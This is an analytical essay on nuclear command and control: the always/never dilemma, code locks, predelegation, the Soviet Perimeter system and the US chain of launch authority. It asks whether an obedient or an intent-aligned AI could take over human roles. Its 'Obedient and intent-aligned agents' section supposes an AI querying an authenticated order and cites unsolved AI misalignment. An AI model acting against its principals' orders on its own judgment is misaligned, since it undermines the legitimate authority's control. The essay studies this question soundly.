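# Obedient AI and the always/never dilemma of nuclear command

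## The two demands on nuclear command

Nuclear command and control is the system of people, procedures and equipment that a nuclear-armed state uses to learn of an attack, decide whether to use its nuclear weapons, and send and execute the order. The term NC3 also covers the communications links. Lin (2025) notes in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons* that in all known systems, the national leader or leaders decide and a human chain of command carries the decision to the launchers. The chain must also prevent a launch when no proper order exists.

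The five states that the Non-Proliferation Treaty recognizes as nuclear powers (China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States) are considering AI for parts of nuclear command, according to *Assessing the implications of integrating AI in nuclear decision-making systems* (Saltini, 2025), though most of the detail is secret. If they adopt it, machines would take over tasks from people in the chain of command, and how much that would matter depends on what those people do now.

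### Always and never

Leaders want their nuclear weapons always to work when they order it and never to work otherwise. The political scientist Peter Feaver (1992), in *Guarding the Guardians*, treated these two demands as a conflict, known as the always/never dilemma. He applied the idea to newer nuclear states in *Command and control in emerging nuclear nations*, an article in which he reasoned from general principles because reliable data on those states were scarce.

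*Use of Nuclear Weapons Authority*, Feaver's (2017) testimony to a US Senate committee, explains both demands. Deterrence requires the "always" because an adversary that believes a clever first strike could leave the arsenal unusable has a powerful incentive to strike early in any crisis. The "never" is needed because even one detonation might set off an escalation that threatens civilization.

Scott Sagan was harsher in *The Limits of Safety* (1993), writing that political authorities had asked the US military "to do the impossible", in a passage reproduced in Milan's *Sagan on the always/never dilemma with nuclear weapons*. The military had to be able to destroy an enormous variety of Soviet targets at any hour of any day, even after absorbing a catastrophic attack, while never having a serious accident, an accidental detonation or an unauthorized use. Feaver describes a balance that each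 generation has to strike again, but Sagan saw a deeper problem. He blamed the failures he had found on the limits of what any organization can do safely, not on incompetence.

The two demands conflict because a safeguard against unauthorized use can also block authorized use. A bank that texts its customer a one-time code before each payment keeps out a thief who has the password, but it also keeps out the customer when his phone has no signal. If the bank lets him print a list of codes at home, he can pay without a signal, but so can anyone who finds the list. Missile crews present the same problem. If a crew can fire only with a code from the capital, it can't start a war on its own, but an enemy can make the missile unusable by destroying the capital or jamming the link. If the crew keeps the code in its own safe, it can still fire after the capital is destroyed, but it can also fire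 without orders.

Without the code, the system would "fail impotent", in Feaver's phrase. The weapon would not fire, which satisfies the "never" demand but not the "always" demand.

Engineers can greatly reduce the risk of accidental detonation without making a nuclear weapon much harder to use. US warheads carry sensors that block detonation unless the weapon undergoes the exact sequence of spin, gravity and altitude change that its intended use would produce. The *Nuclear Surety* chapter of an official US Department of Defense handbook sets the permitted chance of a premature detonation at one in a billion over a weapon's lifetime in normal conditions, and one in a million in an accident. Some trade-offs remain (the explosive that best resists shock is too heavy for some weapons), but the two demands conflict more when the hazard is a person with access, because safeguards against unauthorized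 use may also prevent authorized use.

### Whose order counts

Both demands depend on a proper order, but neither specifies who may give one. A general staff with its own codes and strict discipline could do well on "always" and "never" and still exclude elected leaders from the decision. In *When the Urgency of Time and Circumstances Clearly Does Not Permit*, Feaver and Geers (2017) therefore add a third demand, civilian control far beyond what conventional weapons require, which turns the dilemma into a trilemma. They judge that predelegation, advance permission for subordinates to launch under stated conditions, favors "always" at the expense of the other two demands, although they grant that a president can make the conditions as strict as he likes.

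In the United States, only the president has legitimate authority to order the use of nuclear weapons. *All the King's Weapons* (Knight-Boyle, 2025) shows that it did not start that way. The secretary of war and the army chief of staff approved the July 1945 directive to drop atomic bombs on Japanese cities, and President Truman took authority over further use in August. In 1948 the National Security Council adopted the rule that the chief executive decides on atomic weapons "when he considers such decision to be required", and the Pentagon reaffirmed the president's sole authority in 2024. The rule rests largely on policy tradition, and its usual legal justification is the president's constitutional role as commander-in-chief. President Kennedy remarked in 1962 that the president held this power because of history and that there was no logical reason for it.

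"Legitimate authority" is a safer term than "civilian", which does not fit every country. Pakistan, for example, has spent most of its nuclear history under military rule (Arceneaux, 2015, *Rethinking Command & Control Systems in Emerging Nuclear Nations*). The legitimate authority is whoever the state's own rules entitle to give the order.

### The vocabulary of control

Positive control means the measures that ensure a proper launch order is carried out, the "always" side of the dilemma. Negative control means the measures that prevent any launch without such an order, the "never" side. However, Arceneaux complains that writers have given the terms several meanings, and the Department of Defense uses "under positive control" more broadly, to include protecting weapons against misuse.

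A second pair of terms describes who has the power to launch. Under assertive control the top leadership keeps it, while under delegative control lower commanders have the means to launch. Narang (2019), in *A New Framework for Thinking About Regional NC3*, connects the two pairs by asking what happens when the top leadership stops communicating. An assertive system fails safe, meaning that no weapons are launched. A delegative system "fails deadly", because those who hold the weapons can still use them.

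Narang also distinguishes the ability to launch from the authority to do so. A submarine crew may have everything it needs to fire but no permission. In his view, every state hands over the ability at some point, and states differ mainly in whether they do so in peacetime, early in a conflict, or only deep into a war. Arceneaux (2023), in *Nuclear Command and Control and Strategic Stability*, argues that states whose lower commanders can use nuclear weapons early in a crisis make unintended escalation more likely, even if neither side crosses an established red line.

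### Three wrongful launches

Accidents, in which a weapon goes off through faulty design or careless handling, involve no decision to launch. Where someone does decide, a launch can be wrong in three ways:

- Unauthorized use is a launch that the legitimate authority did not order. An officer might subvert the chain of command for his own ends, or a field commander might fire to avert a defeat.
- Mistaken use is a launch that the legitimate authority ordered on a false belief, such as a false alarm, and would not have ordered had it known the truth.
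- Reckless authorized use is a launch that the legitimate authority ordered and meant, but that a stated standard condemns. The standard may be law, proportion, or the country's own interest.

Mistaken use is a particular worry for a state that plans to launch on warning, which means firing its missiles before incoming weapons can destroy them. Lin observes that if the warning is false, the state starts a nuclear war by mistake. This differs from recklessness because a president who orders retaliation against missiles that do not exist would want someone to stop the order, whereas a president who knows the facts and orders a strike in a rage would not. Recklessness needs a stated standard because people will disagree about cases, and because a lawful launch can still be ruinous for the country that makes it. Knight-Boyle cites a poll in which 61% of Americans were somewhat or very uncomfortable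 with the president's sole authority. Her own concerns include both erratic presidents and the pressure of a crisis on a sane one.

The classic "never" covers only accidents and unauthorized launches. Feaver's testimony defines it as no "accidental or unauthorized use", and Sagan's list has the same scope. According to Arceneaux, *Guarding the Guardians* adds use by third parties. The Department of Defense's *DoDD 3150.02* (2013), a directive on weapon safety, likewise calls for measures to prevent deliberate launch except under emergency war orders or "when directed by competent authority". *Autonomy and machine learning at the interface of nuclear weapons* (Avin and Amadae, 2019) recasts the dilemma as a computer-security policy in which the system must always let authorized personnel detect threats that call for a nuclear response and launch that response, and must never let unauthorized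 personnel launch. The policy requires the system to let personnel detect real threats but sets no limit on false alarms.

So if a president sends a valid order, the launch that follows breaks none of these rules, whether he believes a false alarm or acts out of spite. Under these definitions, an order from the legitimate leader is proper even if it is unwise.

Feaver reminded the senators, however, that the US military trains its people to refuse illegal orders, so an officer ought not to carry out every authentic order. But this training only covers illegal orders, and an order based on a false alarm may look legal to everyone who receives it.

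### Where AI could take over work

AI could enter the chain at four stages, and human judgment does something different at each.

The first is warning. Saltini writes that early-warning systems have had some automation since the Cold War, mostly fixed rules, with people left to assess whether an attack was real. Newer AI could vet possible missile launches before anyone informs the leadership. Lin tests the idea against an incident in November 1979, when someone loaded a training tape into an operational US computer and set off a false alarm. He argues that an AI integrating all the sensor data would "almost certainly" have reported a real attack, because a realistic tape supplies the same data as a real attack. The argument is convincing for a system that receives only sensor data, but weaker for one that could use other evidence. Someone or something has to look beyond the sensors, as the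 Soviet duty officer Stanislav Petrov did when he distrusted a missile alarm in 1983.

The next stage is advice and decision, where AI could draw up options and recommend one. The US military's joint command strategy of 2022 has three pillars, "sense", "make sense" and "act", and *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) describes AI as central to the second. One of the strategy's five lines of effort is to integrate nuclear command and control. Lin knows of no serious proposal to let a computer make the launch decision. He worries about an automated chain from satellites to a confident recommendation, delivered to a national leader who has no other source of information. Such a system would have a human in the loop, since a person must act before the launch can go ahead, but that person would have little basis for refusing.

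Transmission carries the order from the leader to the forces. In 1968, the United States put into operation an automated system for sending launch messages, as *A Stable Nuclear Future* (2019) recounts. The Soviet Perimeter system, or "dead hand", was designed to bypass the normal layers of command, pass authority to the watch officer and beam launch codes down to the missile silos.

Execution is the launch itself. US missile crews cannot fire without a code from outside, and people still have to act once the code arrives. *A Stable Nuclear Future* reports that automation has already cut the time Russia would need to retarget and launch all its missiles to ten seconds after its leadership decides.

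Authors disagree about how far the Soviet Union automated nuclear launch. Schwartz and Horowitz (2025) write in *Out of the Loop* that it deployed an automated launch system, and *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) treats the dead hand, also called Perimeter, as a precedent for automating launch decisions. According to *A Stable Nuclear Future*, Perimeter removed most of the people between the leadership and the missiles, but a human still made the final decision.

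### Obedient and intent-aligned agents

The main worry at the first two stages is whether the AI is right, while at transmission and execution it is whether the AI does as it is told. Two kinds of agent differ on this second point. Both fit the principal-agent framework, in which one party carries out a task for another and the two may differ in their aims and in what they know.

An obedient AI carries out every properly authenticated order and does nothing else. An intent-aligned AI tries to do what its principal wants, so it may question an order that seems to rest on a mistake. Suppose an authenticated launch order arrives while the agent has good evidence that the attack warning that prompted it came from a training tape. The obedient AI launches, while the intent-aligned AI has a reason to query the order, because the leader presumably does not want to retaliate for an attack that never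 happened. If the leader knows the facts and wants the strike anyway, that reason disappears, and the two agents may well behave alike.

Both definitions are idealizations. Saltini lists the misalignment of advanced AI with human values among the technology's unsolved problems. Obedience also prevents unauthorized launches only if the AI can tell which orders are authorized. Feaver and Geers note that a commander with predelegated authority must be able to make an unauthorized launch look authorized to everyone below him. An obedient AI below him would comply. Obedience does not help when communications fail either, since an agent that needs an order will not act if none arrives.

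Within those limits, the obedient AI seems close to satisfying both "always" and "never", because it would neither refuse a proper order nor fire without one. Yet Feaver told the Senate that a system with no human element in the launch sequence had been technically possible for decades, and that every generation of strategic leaders had thought it "foolhardy in the extreme". He said that people in the chain introduce risks but also create opportunities to reduce them. He wanted to know whether subordinates would do their part, "no more and no less", but added "but with appropriate judgment". This leaves open whether perfect obedience solves the dilemma or shows that human judgment is a safeguard missing from "always" and "never".

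## How nuclear states trade readiness against restraint

Some safeguards in nuclear command exist because people can be disloyal, frightened or careless. Others exist because messages get lost and enemies capture weapons, which would still happen if machines replaced the people. The effect of an obedient AI therefore depends on which wrongful launch each safeguard prevents and how that safeguard could also stop a proper launch.

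### Two people and two keys

The two-person rule requires at least two qualified people to be present whenever anyone comes near a nuclear weapon or its controls, so that each can watch the other. Crews of the Minuteman, the US missile based in underground silos, apply the same idea to launches. AMU Edge, an American Military University outlet, describes the procedure with help from the National Museum of the Air Force. The crew unlocked an "Emergency War Order" safe and then turned two keys at the same time in locks 12 feet apart, which one person could not do. A second launch center or an airborne command post also had to agree.

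The two-person rule guards against one person using a nuclear weapon without authorization. It protects less well against two people who conspire. It does nothing to prevent mistaken or reckless use if both officers obey the same authentic order. It can also block a proper launch, because one officer cannot fire if the other is dead or refuses.

People also break the two-person rule. In *NC3 in a Multipolar Nuclear World*, Bracken (2019) recounts that military briefers assured Robert McNamara, the new secretary of defense in 1961, that US nuclear forces were reliable, safe and secure. McNamara sent a junior assistant to inspect the weapon sites. The assistant found widespread violations of the two-person rule, badly implemented warhead locks, and live tactical weapons moving freely near the Warsaw Pact border. Blair (2015), a former Minuteman launch officer, writes that crews had long slept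 on duty in violation of the rule and that the Air Force knowingly ignored it.

### Locks that need a code

A permissive action link is a coded lock built into a nuclear weapon that keeps it from arming until someone enters the code. The code comes with a valid order, and once the crew enters it, the arming sequence can begin. The crew must still release the weapon, and its sensors must still detect the expected flight conditions, before it can detonate. The earliest locks had three-digit mechanical combinations. Later ones take up to twelve digits and disable the weapon after too many wrong entries. Designers buried these later locks deep inside the weapon so that a thief could not simply wire around them.

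President Kennedy ordered the locks in June 1962, in a directive titled "Permissive Links for Nuclear Weapons in NATO" (transcribed in Interhack's *National Security Action Memorandum 160*). The title points to the main worry, since US weapons sat on allied aircraft in Europe. At one allied airfield, inspectors had found a loaded bomber with a foreign pilot in the cockpit and a lone young American sentry with a carbine. Members of Congress asked whether the United States had legally "lost possession" of such weapons, according to OpEdNews' *The U.S. Nuclear Presence* (2020), a repost of National Security Archive material.

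The computer-security researcher Bellovin (2004) adds a military motive for the locks in *The secret code is 00000000*. The Pentagon wanted tactical nuclear weapons close to the West German border, where an invading army might overrun them within days and a desperate junior officer might use one without permission. With locks, it could put them there and still control their use. Bellovin stresses that the locks had nothing to do with US launch officers, and that Kennedy could never have persuaded Congress to accept them on that ground.

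A code lock on a warhead prevents unauthorized use by an ally, a captor or a desperate lieutenant. It does not stop a mistaken or reckless leader, who supplies the code. It also blocks a proper launch if the code fails to arrive or the mechanism jams, a risk that Bellovin says worried the Pentagon a great deal. For the same reason, the US Navy long left its warheads at sea without these locks. Contact with submarines is unreliable and few thieves could reach them, so the Navy relied on procedures that required several keys and much of the crew.

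A state also has an interest in the locks on its rival's weapons, since an unauthorized launch would hit its own territory. *Synthesis Report–NC3 Systems and Strategic Stability* (Hayes, Kampmark and colleagues, 2019) reports workshop participants' view that US attempts to share lock technology with Moscow failed both during and after the Cold War.

### The dispute over eight zeros

Minuteman missiles had a related safeguard. A panel in the launch center had to send an enabling code before the missile would accept the crew's keys. Bellovin distinguishes a use control system, which regulates the missile or aircraft that carries the weapon, from a permissive action link, which is part of the weapon.

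Blair charged that this code consisted of eight zeros until 1977, and that every crew knew it. He wrote that the launch checklist told crews to make sure nobody had dialed in any digit other than zero. According to Commonplace Facts (2020), a history blog, he had raised the lack of security in 1977 and again in 2004, but the story only spread widely in 2013. Nextgov's *Pentagon Insists Nuclear Missile Launch Code Was Never '00000000'* (2014) reports that the House Armed Services Committee then demanded an explanation, and that the military denied anyone had ever enabled a Minuteman with a code of eight zeros.

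Blair answered with official documents. A 1973 technical manual instructed crews to keep the eight code wheels at zero "under normal conditions". The launch checklist of the time had a step for turning the enable switch but none for entering a code, whereas a 1978 manual required crews to insert an unlock code first. He also quotes an official history of the Strategic Air Command, which ran the US bombers and land-based missiles. In 1977 the command set out to end the launch centers' "independent launch capability" by removing the enabling code from them and sending it with the launch order. It did this because it wanted to save money by using fewer crew members, who would need to nap on duty and could not watch their colleagues while asleep.

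Blair has the better evidence about how the system worked. The 1973 manual alone would not settle the matter, since a crew might have changed the wheels for a real launch. But the missing checklist step and the official history both suggest that crews already had everything they needed. If so, the exact digits hardly matter, because even a random number would not have stopped a crew that had it in front of them.

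Blair also claims that the Air Force violated the spirit of Kennedy's directive, but this claim is weaker because the directive concerned weapons in NATO. Bellovin thinks Blair confused the two kinds of control, but was not particularly surprised by the zeros, given the Pentagon's fear that a lock would fail in wartime.

### Proving that an order is genuine

Authentication stops an outsider from imitating the leader. A US launch order, or emergency action message, carries characters that the crew checks against sealed codes in its safe. Since the 1977 change, it has also carried the Minuteman unlock code. The crew cannot act on a genuine order if the message arrives garbled or the crew has lost its codes. Authentication also doesn't stop an authentic order that is based on a false alarm.

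The Soviet system seems to have gone further by constraining the leader himself. According to *The Structure and Operations of Strategic Nuclear Forces*, he first had to issue a "preliminary command", which connected the links of the system. He could then send the launch order only after the early-warning network had transmitted a "missile attack" signal, which normally required radars to confirm what the satellites had detected. For a first strike there would be no attack to detect, so staff at the central command post would have to generate the signal by hand, on the orders of both the leader and the minister of defense.

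This arrangement covers more than the classic "never". The radar requirement reduces the risk of mistaken use, and the second signature makes it harder for one reckless leader to start a war. But a failure in the warning network could delay a proper order. According to the work, which relies heavily on Blair's earlier research, almost no information about the Russian command system is public.

### Screening the people

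Screening guards against unreliable people in the positions that other safeguards depend on. In the United States, staff need certification before they may work with nuclear weapons, and they can lose it over drug use, mental illness or unreliable conduct. Screening is meant to prevent unauthorized use, though a sober and well-trained crew also makes fewer errors. NTI's *Cheating, Drugs, and the Nuclear Codes* reports that in 2014 an Air Force investigation found 11 missile officers guilty of using cocaine and ecstasy, and in the process discovered 34 officers cheating on their monthly certification exams. The Air Force eventually decertified 92 missile officers.

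The episode could be evidence that screening works, because the Air Force caught these officers, or that it doesn't, because they were on duty until then. It also shows how screening can weaken the "always" side, because each removal leaves one fewer officer to carry out a proper order, and a wave of removals in a crisis could leave posts empty.

### Orders given in advance

The measures on the "always" side mostly answer one question: who launches if the leader is dead or out of reach?

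Predelegation is one answer. President Eisenhower's May 1957 authorization, since declassified, allowed the US armed forces to use nuclear weapons in certain circumstances "when the urgency of time and circumstances clearly does not permit a specific decision" by the president. Feaver and Geers report that Eisenhower wrote parts of the instructions himself and wanted the commanders briefed so that they all understood the letter and spirit the same way. Up to seven senior commanders held such authority at some point between his presidency and Gerald Ford's.

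Feaver and Geers argue that predelegation stops an enemy from paralyzing the arsenal by killing the president, and that a launch stays legal because the advance instructions replace the missing order. The alternatives look worse. Constitutional succession is slow, and few of the successors would know the war plans. Passing command down through the military could leave several people acting as president at once as communications fail and recover. Hardening the communications network against every possible attack would be very expensive, while predelegation costs almost nothing.

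The main objection is that restraint depends on the judgment of the commanders who hold the permission. A commander who must act when cut off from the capital cannot depend on a code from there, so no lock can restrain him. General Curtis LeMay, who led the Strategic Air Command, told a presidential commission in 1957 that if he saw Soviet planes massing for an attack he would destroy them on the ground. LeMay himself would have judged whether that met Eisenhower's conditions. A field commander may also prefer to fire his weapons rather than lose them, even when a civilian leader would accept the loss to keep the war from growing.

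A second difficulty is that nobody can write good instructions for a war that nobody can foresee. Project Furtherance, a later US plan, provided in some circumstances for a full nuclear response against both the Soviet Union and China if the president was dead or missing. In October 1968 President Johnson's advisers recommended allowing a response against only one of the two countries and ruling out a nuclear response to a conventional attack. Under the original plan, even perfectly loyal officers might have destroyed a country that had not attacked.

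Feaver and Geers find the case for predelegation stronger for defensive weapons, such as nuclear-tipped air defense missiles, which are useful for only a few minutes and would mostly explode in US and Canadian airspace. Eisenhower still agreed to it reluctantly and worried about how the policy would affect allies. The United States reportedly planned in 1976 to revoke at least part of it. Blair wrote in *Russia's Doomsday Weapons* (1993) that variants of the policy lasted until at least the mid-1980s and were presumably still in force. It is not publicly known whether any exist today.

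Redundant launch crews reduce the need for such permissions, because an enemy would have to destroy every crew to stop a launch. According to the National Park Service, the United States kept one of its Looking Glass aircraft in the air at all times during the Cold War, ready to launch missiles if an attack or a malfunction disabled a ground control center. Redundancy mainly protects against the loss of equipment and crews, but each extra crew able to launch could also misuse that ability. This makes the two-person rule and the codes more important.

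Britain's letters of last resort postpone the decision on whether to retaliate instead of delegating it. Each new prime minister writes by hand to the commanders of the four British missile submarines, who keep the letters in safes on board. A commander opens his only if he concludes that an attack has destroyed the government and killed those entitled to order a launch. Accounts of the options usually include retaliating, holding fire, using his own judgment, and putting the submarine under an ally's command. Officials destroy the letters unopened when the prime minister leaves office, so their contents stay secret.

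The letter a British prime minister leaves for a submarine commander keeps retaliation possible after the prime minister's death, though it can also forbid it. The risk is that the commander wrongly concludes Britain has been destroyed. If the letter orders retaliation and he fires after misinterpreting a long radio silence, the launch is hard to classify. The prime minister did order retaliation, but only if Britain had been destroyed, so the launch counts as unauthorized even though the commander acted in good faith.

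A North Korean statute of September 2022 requires a nuclear strike "automatically and immediately", according to a plan settled in advance, if a hostile attack endangers the command system of the country's nuclear forces. The same statute reserves all decisions on nuclear weapons to Kim Jong Un. It does not specify whether officers or equipment would carry out the strike. The word "endangers" is loose enough that a conventional raid or a communications failure might seem to meet the condition.

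Feaver and Geers observe that publicizing plans for retaliation helps deterrence, but too much detail helps an enemy defeat the system. North Korea publishes the condition under which it would retaliate automatically, which warns others against trying to kill Kim. Britain discloses that its prime ministers write letters of last resort to submarine commanders, but not what the letters say. The United States kept its predelegation of launch authority secret, although presidential delegations are supposed to appear in the *Federal Register*.

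### How Perimeter worked

The Soviet Union built Perimeter because its highly centralized command made a surprise attack on Moscow especially dangerous to its arsenal. A West Hawaii Today (2012) article on Valery Yarynich, the colonel who perfected the system, calls it "partially automatic" and reports that it entered service in 1985.

No design documents are public. The evidence consists mainly of interviews with people who worked on Soviet forces, and the following sequence combines the accounts that agree best:

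1. In a crisis, the leadership switched the system on and gave permission in advance for retaliation.
2. Sensors checked for nuclear explosions on Soviet soil. ABC News' *Russia's 'Doomsday Machine' Still Ready for Action?* lists seismic, radiation and air-pressure sensors.
3. Equipment tested whether communications with the leadership still worked.
4. If there had been explosions and the links were dead, authority to launch passed to duty officers in a hardened bunker. Warrior Maven's *This Might Be Russia's Scariest Doomsday Weapon* quotes David Hoffman's book *The Dead Hand* for this step.
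5. If the officers went ahead, command rockets took off and broadcast launch orders and unlock codes to the remaining missiles. The *Structure and Operations* study puts their broadcast at 20 to 50 minutes and adds that silo missiles could then fire without any action by their local crews.

The last step is the best supported, because the Soviet Union tested it where US intelligence could observe it. Blair recounts that on November 13, 1984, a radio station near Moscow sent the launch order to a command rocket at the Kapustin Yar test site. The rocket relayed the order in flight to an SS-18 missile in Kazakhstan, which left its silo and flew to the Kamchatka peninsula.

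Witnesses disagree about the fourth step. General Varfolomei Korobushin, a former deputy chief of staff of the Soviet missile forces, said in a December 1992 interview that the launch was automatic and nobody needed to push a button (Hines, Mishulovich and Shull 1995, *Soviet Intentions 1965-1985*). Nine months later, the missile engineer Viktor Surikov told Hines and colleagues that his team had designed an automatic trigger with seismic, light and radiation sensors, but that it was never built. Surikov said that his superiors approved the design, but Marshal Akhromeev, the chief of the General Staff, rejected it on Korobushin's advice.

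The *Structure and Operations* study largely supports Surikov's account. Under the original plan, the command rockets would have launched automatically unless someone stopped the countdown in time, so the leadership could have canceled after a false alarm. Planners dropped this mode because they feared they might be unable to stop it. The study concludes that Perimeter became a reserve communication channel, and that people at a command center order the rockets to launch. Blair describes a system closer to full automation, in which a small team in the bunker has little to decide. The team performs "certain mechanical procedures" and the equipment does everything else, including forming the launch order.

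Thompson (2009), who interviewed Yarynich for *Wired*, describes the person in the bunker as having a real choice about whether to launch. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation summarizes Thompson's account as giving one man the authority to retaliate. That man could decline, but he would be a soldier trained to follow checklists, alone underground with signs that his country had just been destroyed. When Thompson asked Yarynich what he would do there, Yarynich replied, "I cannot say if I would push the button."

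Most of these accounts agree that Perimeter left the launch to duty officers rather than firing by itself. Korobushin's contrary testimony deserves some weight because he held high office in the missile forces. There is even less evidence about the system's present state. The Moscow Times (2020) refers to unnamed reports of a system that would trigger launches automatically. Russian Defense Policy's *"Dead Hand" Alive and Modernized?* repeats a Russian news agency's headline that Perimeter has been modernized. The headline was based on remarks by the retired general Viktor Yesin, but Warrior Maven finds it unclear what he meant.

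Blair considered predelegation the US counterpart to the Soviet system, with "less technical gadgetry but more distribution of launching authority". Both would take effect if communications were lost and nuclear weapons exploded on home soil. The Soviet leadership kept central control of retaliation until an attack, when equipment would transfer launch authority, while the United States gave that authority to generals in advance.

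### Delegation in a crisis

Arceneaux warns that early delegation makes unintended escalation more likely, and this risk exists even when every officer is loyal. A commander under attack sees only his own sector, and he may reach the point at which he is authorized to use nuclear weapons before his leader, or the enemy's, understands what has happened.

Arceneaux (2021), in *Command and Control in Regional Nuclear Powers*, argues that if an enemy could cut a state's command system, the state is under pressure to use its nuclear weapons early, before it loses the ability to respond. Many strategists nonetheless assume that a state can easily build forces able to survive a first strike and retaliate.

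The best reply, which that argument also contains, is that a state with a vulnerable arsenal has few alternatives. If it keeps control in the capital, one successful strike there disarms it. According to the Institute for Security and Technology (2019), a vulnerable country feels compelled to protect its arsenal, and its efforts may trigger an arms race or even an accidental or unauthorized war. For Narang, the real choice is when to hand over the ability to launch. A country with missiles hidden at sea can wait, but one with a few launchers and an exposed capital may have to do it early or accept that it might never retaliate.

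The reply explains why such states delegate, but it doesn't show that delegation is safe. Both sides can accept that less vulnerable forces would let states delegate later. Arceneaux thinks outsiders would find it hard to shape command systems directly, and recommends strengthening deterrence in the near term and limited arms control in the long term.

### Trade-offs that depend on human agents

An agent that did only what it was properly ordered to do would need no partner to watch it and no drug testing. The two-person rule can block a launch when a colleague is missing, and personnel screening can leave a post empty. These drawbacks exist only because the agents are human, as does the risk that a commander with advance permission to fire will stretch its terms or fire rather than lose his weapons.

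A weapon guarded by a machine would still need locks and authentication, because an enemy could capture the weapon or forge a message to the machine, just as with a soldier. A machine, like a crew, also cannot unlock a weapon if jamming blocks the code. Storing the code in the machine would avoid this, but the lock would then no longer protect against whoever seizes the machine.

Obedient AI would remove only some of the risks of early delegation. Obedient agents would not panic, but a state with a vulnerable capital would still have to give them launch capability before its capital fell, and its enemy would still have a reason to strike first.

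Launch conditions fixed in advance remain a problem whether a person or a machine follows them, because the difficulty lies in the instructions. A machine would have carried out Project Furtherance against China as faithfully as any general, and it would have depended on its sensors to recognize when the conditions were met. Hines and colleagues asked Korobushin whether an earthquake might set off Dead Hand. He replied only that the system was off and would be activated during a crisis, which is also when people would find a false signal easiest to believe.

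## Where a subordinate's doubt can stop a launch

An obedient AI would carry out a genuine launch order even if the leader gave it by mistake or in a rage, but a human officer might not. How much protection human officers offer depends on where in the chain of command someone can question, delay or refuse a launch, and on what people in those positions have done when they had doubts.

One of the fullest public accounts of the American chain comes from the November 2017 hearing at which Feaver testified. Senators had begun to worry that President Trump might order a nuclear strike on North Korea. The record, the Senate Foreign Relations Committee's *Authority to Order the Use of Nuclear Weapons* (2019), also contains testimony from Robert Kehler and Brian McKeon. Kehler was a retired general who had led US Strategic Command, which controls the country's nuclear forces, and McKeon was a lawyer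 and former acting under secretary of defense for policy. *Senate Examines Launch Authority* (Reif, 2017) reports that all three witnesses argued that the system already had layers of safeguards and urged Congress to be cautious about changing it.

### From the president to the crews

Feaver told the Senate Foreign Relations Committee that a launch can begin with the military waking the president or with the president waking the military. In the first case, warning systems seem to show an attack, and people at the warning centers must judge whether it is real. They are the first people whose doubt can prevent a launch. A missile from Russia takes about 30 minutes to reach the United States, and the president has only part of that time to decide. Feaver expected the system to carry out whatever order the president then gave.

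In the second case there is no attack, and the president wants a strike for reasons of his own, "maybe in an extreme funk", as Feaver put it. He would need many people to cooperate, and they would ask why he wanted the strike. Feaver thought their questions would slow the process down.

Procedure calls for the president to confer by secure phone or video with the secretary of defense and senior commanders before he decides. These advisers can object and may change his mind, but they cannot overrule him. When Senator Cardin asked what they could do if the president rejected their legal advice, Kehler replied that they could state their view. McKeon told the committee that it would be very unusual for a president not to consult anyone, but neither he nor Kehler named a rule that would invalidate an order given without consultation. Senator Udall pointed out that the two-person rule covers everyone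 in the chain except the president.

The president still cannot launch a nuclear weapon himself. A military aide stays near him, carrying the war plans in a briefcase, and the president identifies himself to the Pentagon's command center with codes from a card. The aide might stall, or the officers on duty might ask him to repeat the order. But their job is to check that the caller is the president, and they cannot learn his reasons from the codes.

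McKeon said the formal chain of command runs from the president to the secretary of defense, then to the head of Strategic Command or, for shorter-range weapons in Europe, the head of European Command. The chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the country's highest-ranking officer, is not in the chain. Kehler said that if he had received an order that seemed improper, he would have answered, "I have a question about this," and, "I am not ready to proceed."

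Blair, the former launch officer, objected after the hearing that a president could bypass the head of Strategic Command, Kehler's old post, by sending the order straight to the Pentagon's command center, which would pass it to the crews. The head of Strategic Command might then learn of the order too late to stop it. The procedures are secret, so outsiders cannot settle the matter, but the two accounts may describe different situations. Kehler seems to have been thinking of a strike that takes days of planning, for which a president needs his commanders. Blair was thinking of a president who picks an existing option and wants it carried out at once.

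Launch crews are last in the chain of command and have the least time. Late in the Cold War, about 90 percent of the Minuteman force could reportedly launch within three minutes of an authenticated order (Ford 2010, *Playing for Time on the Edge of the Apocalypse*). An officer can refuse to turn a key, but other crews may be able to launch the same missiles.

Senator Corker, who chaired the hearing, said that nobody can revoke an order once it has been given and verified. Kehler wrote in his statement that the president keeps the ability to end nuclear operations when necessary. Both may be right, because a president can call back a bomber or cancel a later strike, but nobody can recall a missile in flight, even if the president discovers that launching it was a mistake.

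### The duty to refuse an unlawful order

Kehler told the Senate Foreign Relations Committee that an order must come from someone with command authority and must satisfy the law of armed conflict, which requires military necessity, a distinction between military targets and civilians, and proportionate force. Authentication, which a crew can complete in seconds, checks only whether the order came from someone with that authority.

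Hardly anyone below the top can apply the second test, so in practice the duty to refuse falls mainly on a few senior officers. Kehler, who spent much of his early career in missile launch centers, told the senators that he had "no way to know" whether the targets he was told to strike were legal. He relied on his superiors to judge that, and when he later headed Strategic Command, he saw it as his job to resolve legal doubts for the crews. McKeon thought the system was designed to spare a 23-year-old lieutenant such a decision.

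*Just follow orders or obey the law?* (Carpenter and Santoso, 2025) explains that US service members must obey lawful orders and disobey unlawful ones, and that a court-martial can punish them for getting it wrong in either direction. A superior's order is no defense for someone who obeys a "manifestly unlawful" order, such as one to shoot prisoners. In less obvious cases, Feaver said, officers presume that an order from the proper authority is legal. An officer who is merely unsure is therefore expected to obey.

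Senator Young asked whether an officer should judge a nuclear strike disproportionate if the order seemed wrong to him, or only if no reasonable person could defend it. McKeon knew of no strict standard, and Kehler could not name one from memory. Kehler answered that lawyers review the war plans in advance, so they have already resolved the legal issues by the time a president chooses an option from what Kehler called the playbook. Advance review is a sensible way to vet targets, but it works less well for the circumstances of an actual order, because a strike that would be a lawful reply to an attack may be a crime if nobody has attacked.

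The witnesses also differed on whether a president needs permission from Congress. McKeon argued that he does for a preventive war, meaning an attack on a country that is not about to strike. Feaver, who stressed that he was no lawyer, suggested that old United Nations resolutions on Korea might already provide a legal basis for action there. A general who refused to strike North Korea without congressional approval would have to take a side in that dispute, perhaps within an hour.

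Kehler said he did not know exactly what would happen if the general refused. McKeon thought the president would tell the secretary of defense to order the general to comply, and would replace one of them if that failed. He called this a constitutional crisis. Refusing would gain time, and perhaps public attention, but a determined president could look for someone more willing.

Four days after the hearing, General John Hyten, who then led Strategic Command, described a calmer exchange to an audience at a security conference in Halifax. He said that if the president gave an illegal order, he would tell the president it was illegal. The president would ask what would be legal, and the two of them would work out other options. Hyten was assuming that the president would listen. He also spoke only of illegal orders, and did not claim that he could block a lawful strike because he thought it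 foolish.

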